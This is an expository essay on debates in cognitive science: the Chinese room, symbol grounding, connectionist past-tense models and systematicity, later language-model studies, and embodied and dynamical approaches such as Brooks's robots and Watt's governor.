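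The Chinese room argument is mainly about whether a program has a mind. It sets no limit on how well a program can perform, since Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. It is also weaker against the claim that programs explain human thought. Searle thought it incredible that people understand English by doing more of what he does with Chinese symbols in the room, though he admitted that he had not shown this to be false. He called it "an empirical possibility" that a program is part of the explanation, but insisted that nobody had given any reason to believe it.

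### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad took Searle's argument as a reason to change the model. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, not only to the people who interpret them.

Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unknown symbol with other unknown symbols, so the learner never reaches a meaning. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by relying on that language and on knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic model of the mind was in much the same position.

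His argument has two premises. The first is that a symbol system works only on the shapes of its symbols, so any meaning they have comes from an outside interpreter, as the meaning of a printed book comes from its readers. The second is that people's thoughts have meaning without an outside interpreter. It follows that thinking can't consist only of manipulating symbols.

Fodor and others who defended symbolic theories replied that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. On their view, the symbolic part of the mind could stay as it was, with eyes or cameras attached. Harnad thought this reply understated how hard it is to make the connection. To connect "horse" to horses, a system has to recognize them in different positions and lighting, and tell them from mules and donkeys. He thought that explaining how a system does this was nearly the whole problem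 of explaining cognition.

He proposed a model with both symbolic and non-symbolic parts. It would form sensory images that preserve the shapes of things, which would let it compare how alike two horses look. It would also learn, perhaps using a neural network, which features distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It could then build new symbols from old ones. Once it had grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it could learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

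Searle's answer to the robot reply doesn't transfer easily to this model. The model uses images as well as rules about symbols, so a man who only followed the rules would not be doing everything the model does. But recognising a zebra may not be enough for knowing what "zebra" means. Harnad himself wrote that an internal image of a horse doesn't mean a horse any more than the image in a camera does.

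Harnad's argument is therefore most useful as a criticism of explanations. It gives a modeller a reason to doubt that a purely symbolic program can explain how people use words, and suggests what to add to it. He had already argued in *Minds, Machines and Searle* (Harnad, 1989) that the dispute was mainly about an empirical question, namely how much purely symbolic models can do. Psychologists can work on that question without first settling whether any machine has a mind.

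### How weak AI allowed models without minds

Psychologists can compare an adding program's mistakes with people's mistakes without asking whether the computer understands addition. Weak AI allows this sort of use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares it to the use of computers to study the weather, where a computer can simulate a storm without producing one.

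The comparison with weather is limited because meteorologists don't think that the atmosphere follows a program, whereas Newell and Simon did think that people solve problems in steps like those of GPS. Dreyfus had pointed out that a computer can calculate, one step at a time, how a solution of ions reaches equilibrium, although the solution itself doesn't go through those steps. A program may likewise predict what people do without showing how they do it. Anyone who claims that people go through steps like the program's needs evidence about the steps people take, such as records of them thinking aloud.

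Their position doesn't fit neatly into either of Searle's categories. It goes beyond weak AI, because they offered the program as the explanation and not just as a tool for testing one. But it doesn't require strong AI, which Searle defined as a claim about both computers and people. A cognitive modeller needs only the claim about people, and could accept that people follow steps like a program's while denying that a computer understands anything when it follows them.

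The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" later changed meaning, which made them less useful to modellers. For Searle, weak AI was a way to study people, and a program that did every job a person can do might still have no mind. The Open University's *Weak artificial intelligence* quotes his definition but describes weak AI as "an intensely practical, engineering discipline". Alberts uses "strong AI" for the attempt to model all of human behaviour at once, and "weak AI" for systems that do narrow tasks. A psychologist who reads "weak AI" in the newer sense might reasonably think it has nothing to do with cognitive modelling.

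### Whether the arguments changed the label

AI and the simulation of thought were already considered separate before these arguments were made. Dreyfus took the separation for granted in 1965, when he wrote about workers in "cognitive simulation", who wanted to copy human processes, and workers in "artificial intelligence", who did not. He criticised both groups, but his harshest remarks on scientific method were about cognitive simulation, so a psychologist who agreed with him had little reason to think that adopting that name would avoid his criticism.

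In *Cognitive science and the computer metaphor* (1991), Searle also criticised cognitive science by name, using the term for the research programme based on AI's computational model of the mind. LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences?* similarly cites Dreyfus and Searle among the critics of the classical approach within cognitive science, and doesn't present their objections as a reason to call the field something other than AI.

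Some researchers kept cognitive modelling and AI together. Marty Ringle argued in *AI Magazine* for cognitive modelling as an approach to AI. Harnad worked in a cognitive science laboratory and wrote about models of the mind, but he published his 1989 paper on Searle in an artificial intelligence journal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Weak artificial intelligence*, Antonio Lieto holds that current AI and cognitive modelling both fit the weak AI hypothesis. If so, someone who accepts Searle's argument can use either name.

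Thompson comes closer to using Searle's distinction to separate the fields. He proposes a "strong CogSci hypothesis", that the only way to make an intelligent artefact is to reconstruct human intelligence, and a weak one, that an artefact could be intelligent in a distinctly non-human way. But both hypotheses concern how to build an intelligent machine, not whether it would have a mind, and Thompson doesn't give the Chinese room as his reason for separating cognitive science from AI.

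The arguments may still have influenced people who never wrote about their choice of name. After 1980, a psychologist who called a program artificial intelligence risked having to explain that it was not supposed to understand anything. Calling it a "cognitive model" avoided this. That motive is plausible, but none of these authors reports having it.

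## Neural network models and the dispute over mental rules

Philosophers could attack symbolic programs without offering a replacement, but in the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists offered connectionist networks as one. These networks learn from examples and contain no written rules. If such a network could do what people seem to do by following rules, psychologists would have less reason to think that people have rules in their heads. The best-known test case was the past tense of English verbs.

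### How a network computes and learns

A unit receives signals from other units through connections, and each connection has a weight. A positive weight pushes the unit towards switching on, and a negative weight pushes it towards staying off. The unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it switches on if the total is above a threshold.

Many networks replace this sharp cut-off with an S-shaped curve, the logistic or sigmoid function. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), used the curve to set the probability that a unit switches on:

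probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold) / T))

The probability is one half when the total equals the threshold, and it rises as the total rises. T controls how random the unit is. At a very low T, the unit behaves almost like one with a sharp cut-off.

Their network learned by a procedure Frank Rosenblatt had developed for perceptrons. After each attempt, the procedure compares every output unit with its correct state. If the unit is right, nothing changes. If it is off and should be on, the procedure adds a small amount to the weight from every active input and lowers the threshold by the same amount. If the unit is on and should be off, it does the opposite.

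Suppose a unit has a threshold of 0 and three inputs, two of them active, and it stays off when it should be on. The step size is 1, as in the past-tense network.

| Input | Signal | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The total was 2 − 3 = −1, and the same inputs now give 3 − 2 = 1. The threshold has also dropped to −1. If T is 1, the chance that the unit switches on has risen from 27% to 88%. The change might make the unit respond wrongly to another pattern, so training has to go through all the patterns many times.

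Rosenblatt proved that the procedure will find weights that give the right answers if such weights exist, but for some tasks none do. As Abrahamsen and Bechtel recount, Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could not solve certain important problems, such as telling whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Few people worked on networks in the 1970s. Interest revived after a small meeting in San Diego in 1979, and by 1986 researchers had a method, backpropagation, for training networks with several layers of connections, though the past-tense network had only one layer that learned.

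### Why networks appealed to psychologists

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began by observing that people are slower and less precise than machines, yet far better at recognising objects, understanding language and learning from experience. They used the term "parallel distributed processing" for networks in which many units work at once and each piece of knowledge is spread over many connections.

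Neural networks appealed to researchers partly because they could learn. By the late 1970s, according to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, researchers had made little progress in getting symbolic models to learn from experience or in making them less brittle. A symbolic program may stop when it has no rule for a slightly unusual input. In a neural network, many connections contribute to each answer, so damage to a few of them, or an incomplete input, may make the answer only a little worse.

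Networks also respond to similarity without being instructed to. Two inputs that activate many of the same units use many of the same connections, so whatever the network learns about one affects the other. In an earlier model of reading by Rumelhart and McClelland, units for whole words supported the units for their letters. Both the model and human readers recognised letters about as easily in SLNT, which breaks the rules of English spelling, as in SLET, which follows them. A theory in which readers use spelling rules would have predicted a difference.

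In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn were not persuaded that graceful failure favoured neural networks. They pointed out that a symbolic model could partially activate a rule when its conditions were nearly met, and that at least one well-known network failed quite unnaturally when its input was incomplete. They were right that neither partial activation nor graceful failure is unique to one kind of model, but connectionists got both from the basic design, while symbolic modellers usually had to add them.

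### The past-tense network

Young children often begin by using a few common past tenses correctly, such as "went" and "came". Later they say "goed" or "wented", sometimes in the same conversation as "went", and over several years these errors become rare. While they are still making them, children can also add "-ed" to an invented verb. Jean Berko found in 1958 that children who had learned to use "rick" for an action tended to say "ricked". Psychologists took this as good evidence that children work out a rule, because nobody had taught them "goed" or "ricked".

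Rumelhart and McClelland thought a rule might describe what children do without existing in their minds. They borrowed a comparison with a honeycomb from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular pattern, but the pattern forms because balls of wax press against each other, without any statement of the rule.

Rumelhart and McClelland first showed the idea in a tiny network with eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern had one active unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The regular response was to repeat the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The only exception was 1-4-7, which stayed the same. When the network saw only the exception and one regular pattern, it learned both fairly well. When it was trained on all 18 possible patterns, it wrongly gave 1-4-8 for the exception after ten rounds, because the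 17 regular patterns had shifted its weights towards the swap. After 500 rounds, it got nearly everything right. Using the same learning procedure throughout, the network had made the equivalent of the error "goed" and recovered from it.

To represent the sounds of real verbs, Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, so that "came" became start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. There are more than 40,000 such triples, and a network with a unit for each would need about two billion connections. They therefore used units that responded to broader features, with 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense. One unit responded to any vowel between two consonants of the type that includes k, p and m, so both "came" and "cape" would activate it. They also switched on many units that nearly matched a word, so that learning would spread to similar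 words.

The training had two phases:

1. The network saw ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each.
2. They added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and showed it all 420 verbs another 190 times.

At the end of the first phase, the network did well on the common verbs, but its performance on the irregular ones fell as soon as the second phase began. For about 20 rounds, regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct forms. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. In this part of the study, the researchers gave the network a short list of forms, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and measured how well each one matched its output, so "gived" was not a free answer.

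The network also reproduced finer details of children's errors. Forms like "wented" became more common relative to forms like "goed" as training went on. Stan Kuczaj had found the same change in children as they got older. In data from Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin, preschool children regularised verbs like "blow" most often and verbs like "catch" and "feel" much less, and the network showed a similar order. Bybee and Slobin had suggested that "blow" and "blew" sound so different that children don't realise they belong together. That can't explain the network's errors, since it always received the two forms as a pair. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore proposed a new explanation for the children's errors, that "blew" is hard because few other verbs change in the same way, whereas "caught" and "felt" at least end in a t sound, as many regular past tenses do.

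Finally, they tested the network on 86 verbs it had never seen, without letting it learn from them. This time it could produce any string of sounds. It mostly treated new irregular verbs as regular, giving "catched" and "digged", but it also produced "wept" and "clung". For 60 of the 72 new regular verbs, the correct form was among its stronger responses.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince examined the same results and reached a much lower score, counting 24 of the 72 new regular verbs as failures. For six, including "jump" and "pump", the network had no strong response. For the other 18, it either gave only wrong answers or gave a wrong answer alongside the right one. Rumelhart and McClelland had counted 12 of these 18 as successes because the network also gave the right answer. Some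 of the errors were strange, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured".

Rumelhart and McClelland had noted that children aren't perfect at this either, since Berko's subjects gave regular past tenses for only 51% of her invented verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children, and that adults, in any case, have no trouble forming the past tense of "jump". They traced the network's failures to its lack of a way to represent "any verb stem, whatever it sounds like". A rule that adds an ending to a stem works even when the verb has unfamiliar sounds, but the network had learned only associations between particular sounds.

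For the same reason, the network could not tell "ring" (past tense "rang") from "wring" (past tense "wrung"), because the two verbs sound alike and had the same code. Similarly, a baseball player whose hit is caught has "flied out", not "flown out". Pinker and Prince explained that this verb comes from the noun "fly", meaning a ball hit high in the air, and that verbs made from nouns take the regular ending even when they sound like irregular verbs. Adding units for meaning would separate "ring" from "wring", but meaning doesn't predict which of them becomes "rang", and "flied out" seems to depend on the word's grammatical history.

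They also criticized the code for sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but the two words contain exactly the same triples. The code also made "slit" and "silt" look unrelated. The network could easily have learned to form the past tense by reversing the verb's sounds, which no human language does.

The most serious objection to the network as a model of children concerned its training. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to about 80% between the two phases, and the errors began exactly at the jump. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this by suggesting that children's vocabularies also grow suddenly and take in many regular verbs. Pinker and Prince checked records of four children's speech and found that regular verbs stayed at around half of the total, with no jump before the errors started. They also noted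 that most common English nouns have regular plurals from the start, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots", more than a year after his first recorded "feet".

Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. Researchers can change the training or the code for sounds, and they later found that networks with an extra layer could make temporary errors of this kind with a fixed vocabulary. The lack of a symbol for "stem" is harder to fix without giving up the claim that rules are unnecessary. Pinker and Prince also praised the network as a *tour de force* and admitted that no theory based on rules made such precise predictions about children. They sketched a symbolic program in which possible rules gain strength with each example and compete, and showed that it could also overregularise. Since either kind of model could produce "goed", the error didn't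 settle the question.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn cared less about verbs. They thought connectionists were wrong to focus their attack on explicit rules, which a symbolic machine doesn't need because an engineer can build its rules into the wiring. The machine does need symbols with parts, and a way of processing them that depends on how those parts are combined.

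They argued for such symbols on the grounds that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Language is systematic too, since a native speaker who can say one of these sentences can say the other, while a tourist with a phrase book may know only one. If thoughts are made of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, put together in a certain order, this is easy to explain, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same way of combining them. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the other half of this idea, which is that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts. The meaning of "Mary loves John", for example, depends on the meaning of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

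A network could instead have one unit for John-as-lover and another for Mary-as-loved. Switching on both would represent John loving Mary. But neither unit shares any part with a unit for Mary-as-lover, which the network might not have. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network that represents both John loving Mary and Mary loving John. They objected that someone could just as easily build one that represents only the first, so connectionism doesn't explain why no minds are like that.

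If a network does contain symbols with parts, they argued, it is a symbolic mind that happens to be built from units and connections. The VAX, a common computer of the time, was also a network of simple switches, but nobody would explain its programs by describing the switches. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma: a network that cannot explain systematic thought is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

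Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against neural network models depends on thought being as systematic as they claimed. They extended the claim to animals, betting, without experiments, that no animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but be unable to learn the reverse. Symbols with parts make systematic thought easy, but guaranteeing it takes a further assumption about the rules for combining them. A programmer can, for example, write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". The contrast with networks is therefore less sharp than they suggested.

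### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a member of the parallel distributed processing group, accepted that thoughts have structure but denied that networks must represent it as a symbolic program does. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, he held that a network uses many smaller "sub-symbols" to represent what a symbolic theory represents with one symbol. He later used a mathematical operation called the tensor product to show how a pattern of activity could contain a sentence's structure.

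In a small example, the pattern for John is (1, 2) and the pattern for Mary is (3, 1). The role of lover has the pattern (1, 1), and the role of loved has the pattern (1, −1). To put John in the role of lover, the network multiplies each number for John by each number for the role, which gives (1, 1, 2, 2). Mary as the loved gives (3, −3, 1, −1). The network adds the two results to represent "John loves Mary" as (4, −2, 3, 1). The same steps give (4, 2, 3, −1) for "Mary loves John".

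No single number in these patterns stands for John, but the network can still compute who the lover is. It multiplies the first pair of numbers by the lover pattern, adds the results and halves the total, then does the same with the second pair. For "John loves Mary", this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the pattern for John. For the other sentence it gives (3, 1), the pattern for Mary. Any network that builds its patterns this way can represent both thoughts if it can represent either.

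Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the parts aren't really there. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page and can have effects of its own. One can calculate John's pattern from Smolensky's combined pattern, but only the combined numbers exist and have effects. Smolensky thought this was exactly what distinguished his theory from a mere implementation. He saw a description in symbols as a good approximation to what the network does, much as Newton's physics is to a more exact theory.

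He showed that a network can have structured representations without storing symbols one after another. But his scheme explains less well why all minds are systematic, because connectionism didn't require him to build the network that way.

### Later tests of rules and combination

The past-tense debate went on for decades. In the 1990s, a symbolic learning program did better than existing networks on unseen verbs, and then a redesigned network beat the program. McClelland and Patterson argued that a rule should appear suddenly and ignore a verb's sound and meaning, whereas children learn the regular past tense gradually and are sensitive to both. This evidence counts against a simple rule, but less against the program that Pinker and Prince had sketched, whose rules also gained strength gradually.

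Seidenberg and Plaut concluded 25 years later that it was not clear who had won the dispute. They thought the network's main ideas had still changed the study of language by drawing attention to the statistical patterns in what people hear.

More powerful networks then removed several of the old objections. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), by Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell, used a network that reads a verb and produces its past tense one sound at a time, so it no longer needed the code based on triples. The network learned nearly all of its training verbs and gave the right form for nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. *Are We There Yet?* (2019), by Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater, tested whether the network also behaved like people by comparing its responses to invented verbs with theirs. The match varied between training runs, and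 even the combined results fitted people's responses less well than an older rule-based model did.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematic combination in a similar way in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, and the networks did almost perfectly on new commands that resembled the training set. The researchers then taught them "jump" on its own, along with many combinations of other verbs, and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The networks got about 1% right at best. A person who knows what "twice" means has no such trouble, so this was close to the failure Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

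Five years later the same two researchers largely overcame it. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they trained a network on many small artificial tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so it had to learn how to combine words from a few examples. It then did about as well as people on new tasks and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. A standard network can therefore learn to be systematic, but this one learned through special training, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a design that guarantees systematicity.

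Researchers studying large language models have moved from asking what networks can do to asking how they do it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues (2025) studied how models complete patterns such as "do mi do, la fa la, so re …". They found that some parts of the model convert the words into something like variables, recording only that the third item repeats the first. Other parts continue the pattern using these variables, and still others turn the result back into a word. This mechanism, which nobody had built in, is very close to what Pinker and Prince said the past-tense network lacked.

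In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found less evidence of rules. They gave the language model GPT-J invented adjectives and recorded whether it preferred to turn them into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Where real English words vary between the two endings, a model based on similarity to stored words predicted GPT-J's choices much better than one based on rules. GPT-J dates from 2021, so newer models may differ. The two results are compatible, because a network may use variables for one task and similarity for another.

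This outcome fits neither side's original position very well. In 1988, Pinker and Prince had described a middle possibility, in which networks would lead researchers to discover new kinds of symbols rather than replace symbols or merely implement the familiar ones. The variables that Yang and colleagues found are a reasonable candidate for such a new kind. Examining language models alone can't show whether people have anything similar.

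### Connectionism and the name "artificial intelligence"

Connectionists in psychology often described themselves by contrast with AI. When McClelland and colleagues asked what makes people smarter than machines, they called "software" the classic answer one might expect from artificial intelligence, and set out to give a different one. Their group also wanted to replace the "computer metaphor" for the mind with a "brain metaphor". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the older view had always been a literal hypothesis that the mind has the design of a symbolic computer.

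Neural networks had been part of AI since the Dartmouth proposal, so the connectionists evidently meant symbolic AI when they wrote "artificial intelligence". Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote the passage about software with McClelland and Rumelhart, was a computer scientist, and Abrahamsen and Bechtel report that AI researchers took part in the San Diego meeting that revived the subject. But Minsky, one of AI's founders, had helped push networks out of favour, and the AI that psychologists encountered for most of the 1970s was symbolic.

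The dispute was also not between psychology and AI, since the best-known defenders of symbols were psychologists, a linguist and a philosopher. Pinker and Prince called the processing of symbolic expressions the "central dogma" of modern cognitive science, and defended it. A psychologist who took up networks in 1986 was therefore breaking with much of cognitive science as well as symbolic AI, and was using a learning procedure long known in AI.

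The contrast became harder to draw as neural networks became the main method of AI. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe connectionism as one of the approaches to AI, and say that research on language models has blurred its old distinction from the symbolic approach. By 2025, a psychologist could no longer keep away from AI by building a neural network, as had been possible in 1986.

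## Theories that start from the body and its surroundings

Connectionists replaced written rules with learned connections, but most of them still thought of cognition as computation over internal representations, states in the head that stand for things in the world. From the mid-1980s, some roboticists, psychologists and philosophers questioned this view too. They objected to the idea behind GPS and most robots of the time, that a mind builds a model of its surroundings, plans with the model and only then acts. Lyon and Keijzer's *The Human Stain* cites William Bechtel and colleagues, who described an "identity crisis" in cognitive science in these years and traced it to renewed interest in neural networks, the brain and the environment.

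### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, so he was disagreeing with other AI researchers. They usually programmed a robot as a sequence of steps, from sensing through modelling and planning to movement, and every step had to work before the robot could do anything. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the work by behaviour instead. He first built and debugged a complete system that kept the robot from hitting things. Then, without changing that system, he added a second layer that made the robot wander.

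Suppose there is a chair ahead of the robot and slightly to its left. The two layers interact like this:

1. The avoiding layer takes readings from a ring of twelve sonar sensors. It treats each point they detect as a force pushing the robot away, and adds up the forces. A chair half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one a metre away. If the total is large enough, a module called Runaway sends a command to turn and move off.
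2. The wandering layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds, in this case straight ahead. Its Avoid module combines that heading with the total force from the lower layer, which gives a course that bends to the right of the chair.
3. Avoid's command replaces Runaway's on its way to the motors. When the wandering layer sends nothing, Runaway's commands get through again. Throughout, another module in the avoiding layer can halt the robot if something is directly in front of it.

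Neither layer stores a map of the room. The nearest thing to one is the latest set of sonar readings, arranged by direction and distance from the robot.

The robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. Brooks reported no collisions under the avoiding layer, though he added that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. Two people could herd the robot through a doorway. With a partly finished third layer, it headed for distant points. If a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, the robot stopped where the push of the wall balanced the pull of the goal, and stayed there until a module detected that the robot was idle and started searching for a new goal.

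One of Brooks's starting assumptions was that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment rather than a complex control system. He cited Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* for this idea, so he took part of his case against symbolic AI from one of its founders.

In 1986, Brooks called map-making crucial and planned higher layers that would build maps, reason about objects and make plans. By 1991 his position had hardened. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described robots made of parallel "activity producers" that each deal directly with the world, and he thought it better "to use the world as its own model". In *Intelligence without Reason*, he complained that traditional AI had started from thought and reason, which people know about only through introspection. But a later historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him denying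 that he had ruled out all representation. He rejected AI's traditional schemes and explicit goals, but allowed partial models of the world.

The robots showed that moving around safely takes much less planning than most AI researchers had assumed. Extending their abilities by adding layers was harder. Herbert, a later robot that collected drink cans, was very unreliable. Engineers who tried the design found that the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change could mean redesigning the whole controller. Another critic questioned the need for robots at all. *Intelligence without Robots* proposed programs that act inside operating systems and databases, which are also real environments and are much cheaper to experiment in.

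### Van Gelder and the steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder wanted an example that could rival the programmed computer as a picture of the mind. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) he chose a device that James Watt had adapted to control steam engines. An engine drives machinery through a flywheel, which has to turn at a steady speed even though the load and the steam pressure vary. A valve controls the supply of steam. Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, gives van Gelder's outline of how a computational governor would do the job:

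1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

Watt's centrifugal governor doesn't go through these steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

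Two equations describe the arms and the engine. In words, the acceleration of an arm is the outward effect of the spinning, minus the effects of gravity and friction. The engine gains or loses speed depending on whether the drive from the steam is greater or smaller than the load. *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System* gives the equations in a form equivalent to this:

φ″ = (cΩ)² sin φ cos φ − (g/l) sin φ − (b/m) φ′

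Ω′ = (μ cos φ − F) / I

Here φ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, and Ω is the speed of the flywheel. One prime marks a rate of change, and two mark the rate at which that rate changes. The spindle turns c times as fast as the flywheel. The length of an arm is l, the mass of a ball is m, friction is b, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. F is the load, I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, and μ sets how strongly the steam drives the engine.

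When the spindle turns steadily at 48 revolutions a minute, its half-metre arms hang about 39° from the vertical. At 55 revolutions a minute, they settle at about 54°. Since cos φ is smaller at the wider angle, the drive from the steam is about a quarter weaker, and the engine slows down.

The speed of the engine appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine. Van Gelder called this relationship coupling: each part continuously affects how the other changes. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sets out the argument that van Gelder built on it in an earlier version of his paper:

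1. In the sense that matters to cognitive science, computing means manipulating representations.
2. The angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed. The two match only when the engine is running steadily, and the governor matters most when it isn't. The angle is also both a cause and an effect of the speed.
3. So the governor controls the engine without computing.
4. People also have to deal with surroundings that keep changing as they act, so cognition may work in a similar way.

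The last step is an analogy, and van Gelder left the question of how far it holds to experiment. Most critics disputed the second step. Hutson reports Bechtel's reply that the valve uses the arms as a stand-in for the engine's speed, which makes the relationship more than a correlation. If the arms lag behind the engine, they still represent its speed, but inaccurately.

*When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the governor does compute, and that philosophers should find another counterexample. By the researchers' definition, a physical process computes when something uses it to get the result of an abstract calculation. Here the user is the engine, standing in for the engineer who designed it, and the result is the difference between the actual and desired positions of a collar that rises and falls with the arms. They accept that the governor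 as a whole is not a computer.

By the same definition, an old thermostat with a coiled metal strip computes too. If the brain computes only in this sense, it need not contain symbols or work in steps, so the conclusion gives little support to Newell and Simon's view. According to Wheeler, van Gelder had already granted that one could call the governor an analog computer in a weak sense. The remaining question is whether it helps to call the angle of the arms a representation. Baltieri and colleagues (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, even described the governor in terms of a theory of prediction and inference, which they recommended as a mathematical tool. Because the governor fits so many descriptions, we can't use it to decide which one is right for the mind.

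Chater and Hahn (1998) objected to the hypothesis itself, arguing that van Gelder's three marks of a dynamical system also apply to Turing machines, the abstract devices that define step-by-step computation. A narrower definition would exclude Turing machines, but they thought it would leave the hypothesis too vague to be an interesting claim about cognition. The best answer to this objection is a dynamical model of something people do.

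### A dynamical model of two fingers

The psychologist Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time. At low speeds they could comfortably do this in two ways, with the fingers moving as mirror images or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they sped up, the parallel pattern became unsteady, and eventually they could keep up only the mirror pattern. When they slowed down again, they could not return to the parallel pattern until they were going somewhat slower than when they had lost it.

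Kelso, Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz modelled this with a single variable, p, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° in the mirror pattern and 180° in the parallel one.

rate of change of p = −a sin p − 2b sin 2p

Both patterns make the right-hand side zero, so either could continue forever if undisturbed. After a small disturbance, p always returns to 0°, but it returns to 180° only while b is more than a quarter of a. In the model, b shrinks relative to a as the fingers speed up, so at some point even a tiny wobble grows until the fingers switch to the mirror pattern. When they slow back down past that speed, they don't switch back, because the mirror pattern is still stable.

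The model doesn't need a list of instructions to the fingers to predict when people will switch. But wagging one's fingers takes very little thought, so someone who believes in symbolic planning could accept the whole model as an account of movement.

### Four kinds of objection

Several programmes drew on ideas like these, and people often treat them as one. They deny different things.

| Programme | What its supporters deny | Example |
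|---|---|---|
| Ecological psychology | That perception requires an internal model of the scene | A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it keeps rising steadily in view, without working out where it will land |
| Situated cognition | That people think with symbols that work the same way in every setting | A dieter who needs three-quarters of two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese measures out two-thirds, pats it flat and cuts away a quarter |
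| Embodied cognition | That the body only supplies input to the mind and carries out its orders | A small vehicle steers towards a lamp because each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side |
| Dynamical systems theory | That thinking consists of separate computational steps | The arms of Watt's governor and the engine affect each other continuously |

James Gibson founded ecological psychology. The dieter example comes from research on everyday arithmetic by the anthropologist Jean Lave and colleagues, and the vehicle example comes from a book by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg.

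A researcher can accept one of these denials and reject another. Hoffmann (2021) rejects the separation of mind and body but keeps representation. In *Learning Body Models*, he counts the dynamical approach to child development as a variety of embodied cognition and agrees that a body may sometimes be its own best model. Yet he builds humanoid robots that learn internal representations of their bodies, and he considers them the key to using tools and adapting to growth.

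### Thinking about things that are absent

Brooks's robot responds to a chair in front of it, and the governor responds to the engine it is attached to. People also think about things that aren't there. Someone deciding in December where to plant beans in April has no seedlings or warm soil to react to. Hutson argues that any flexible behaviour requires predicting such conditions, and that representation is the only way to do so. He mentions one doubter, Randall Beer, who agrees that such an agent needs internal states but doesn't think they have to be representations.

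Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio also pointed out in 1994 that people can respond to abstract features, which objects can share without being physically alike. For example, a person can sort the contents of a house by what each object would fetch at auction, although valuable things have no shape or colour in common. The engine's speed, by contrast, acts on the governor directly.

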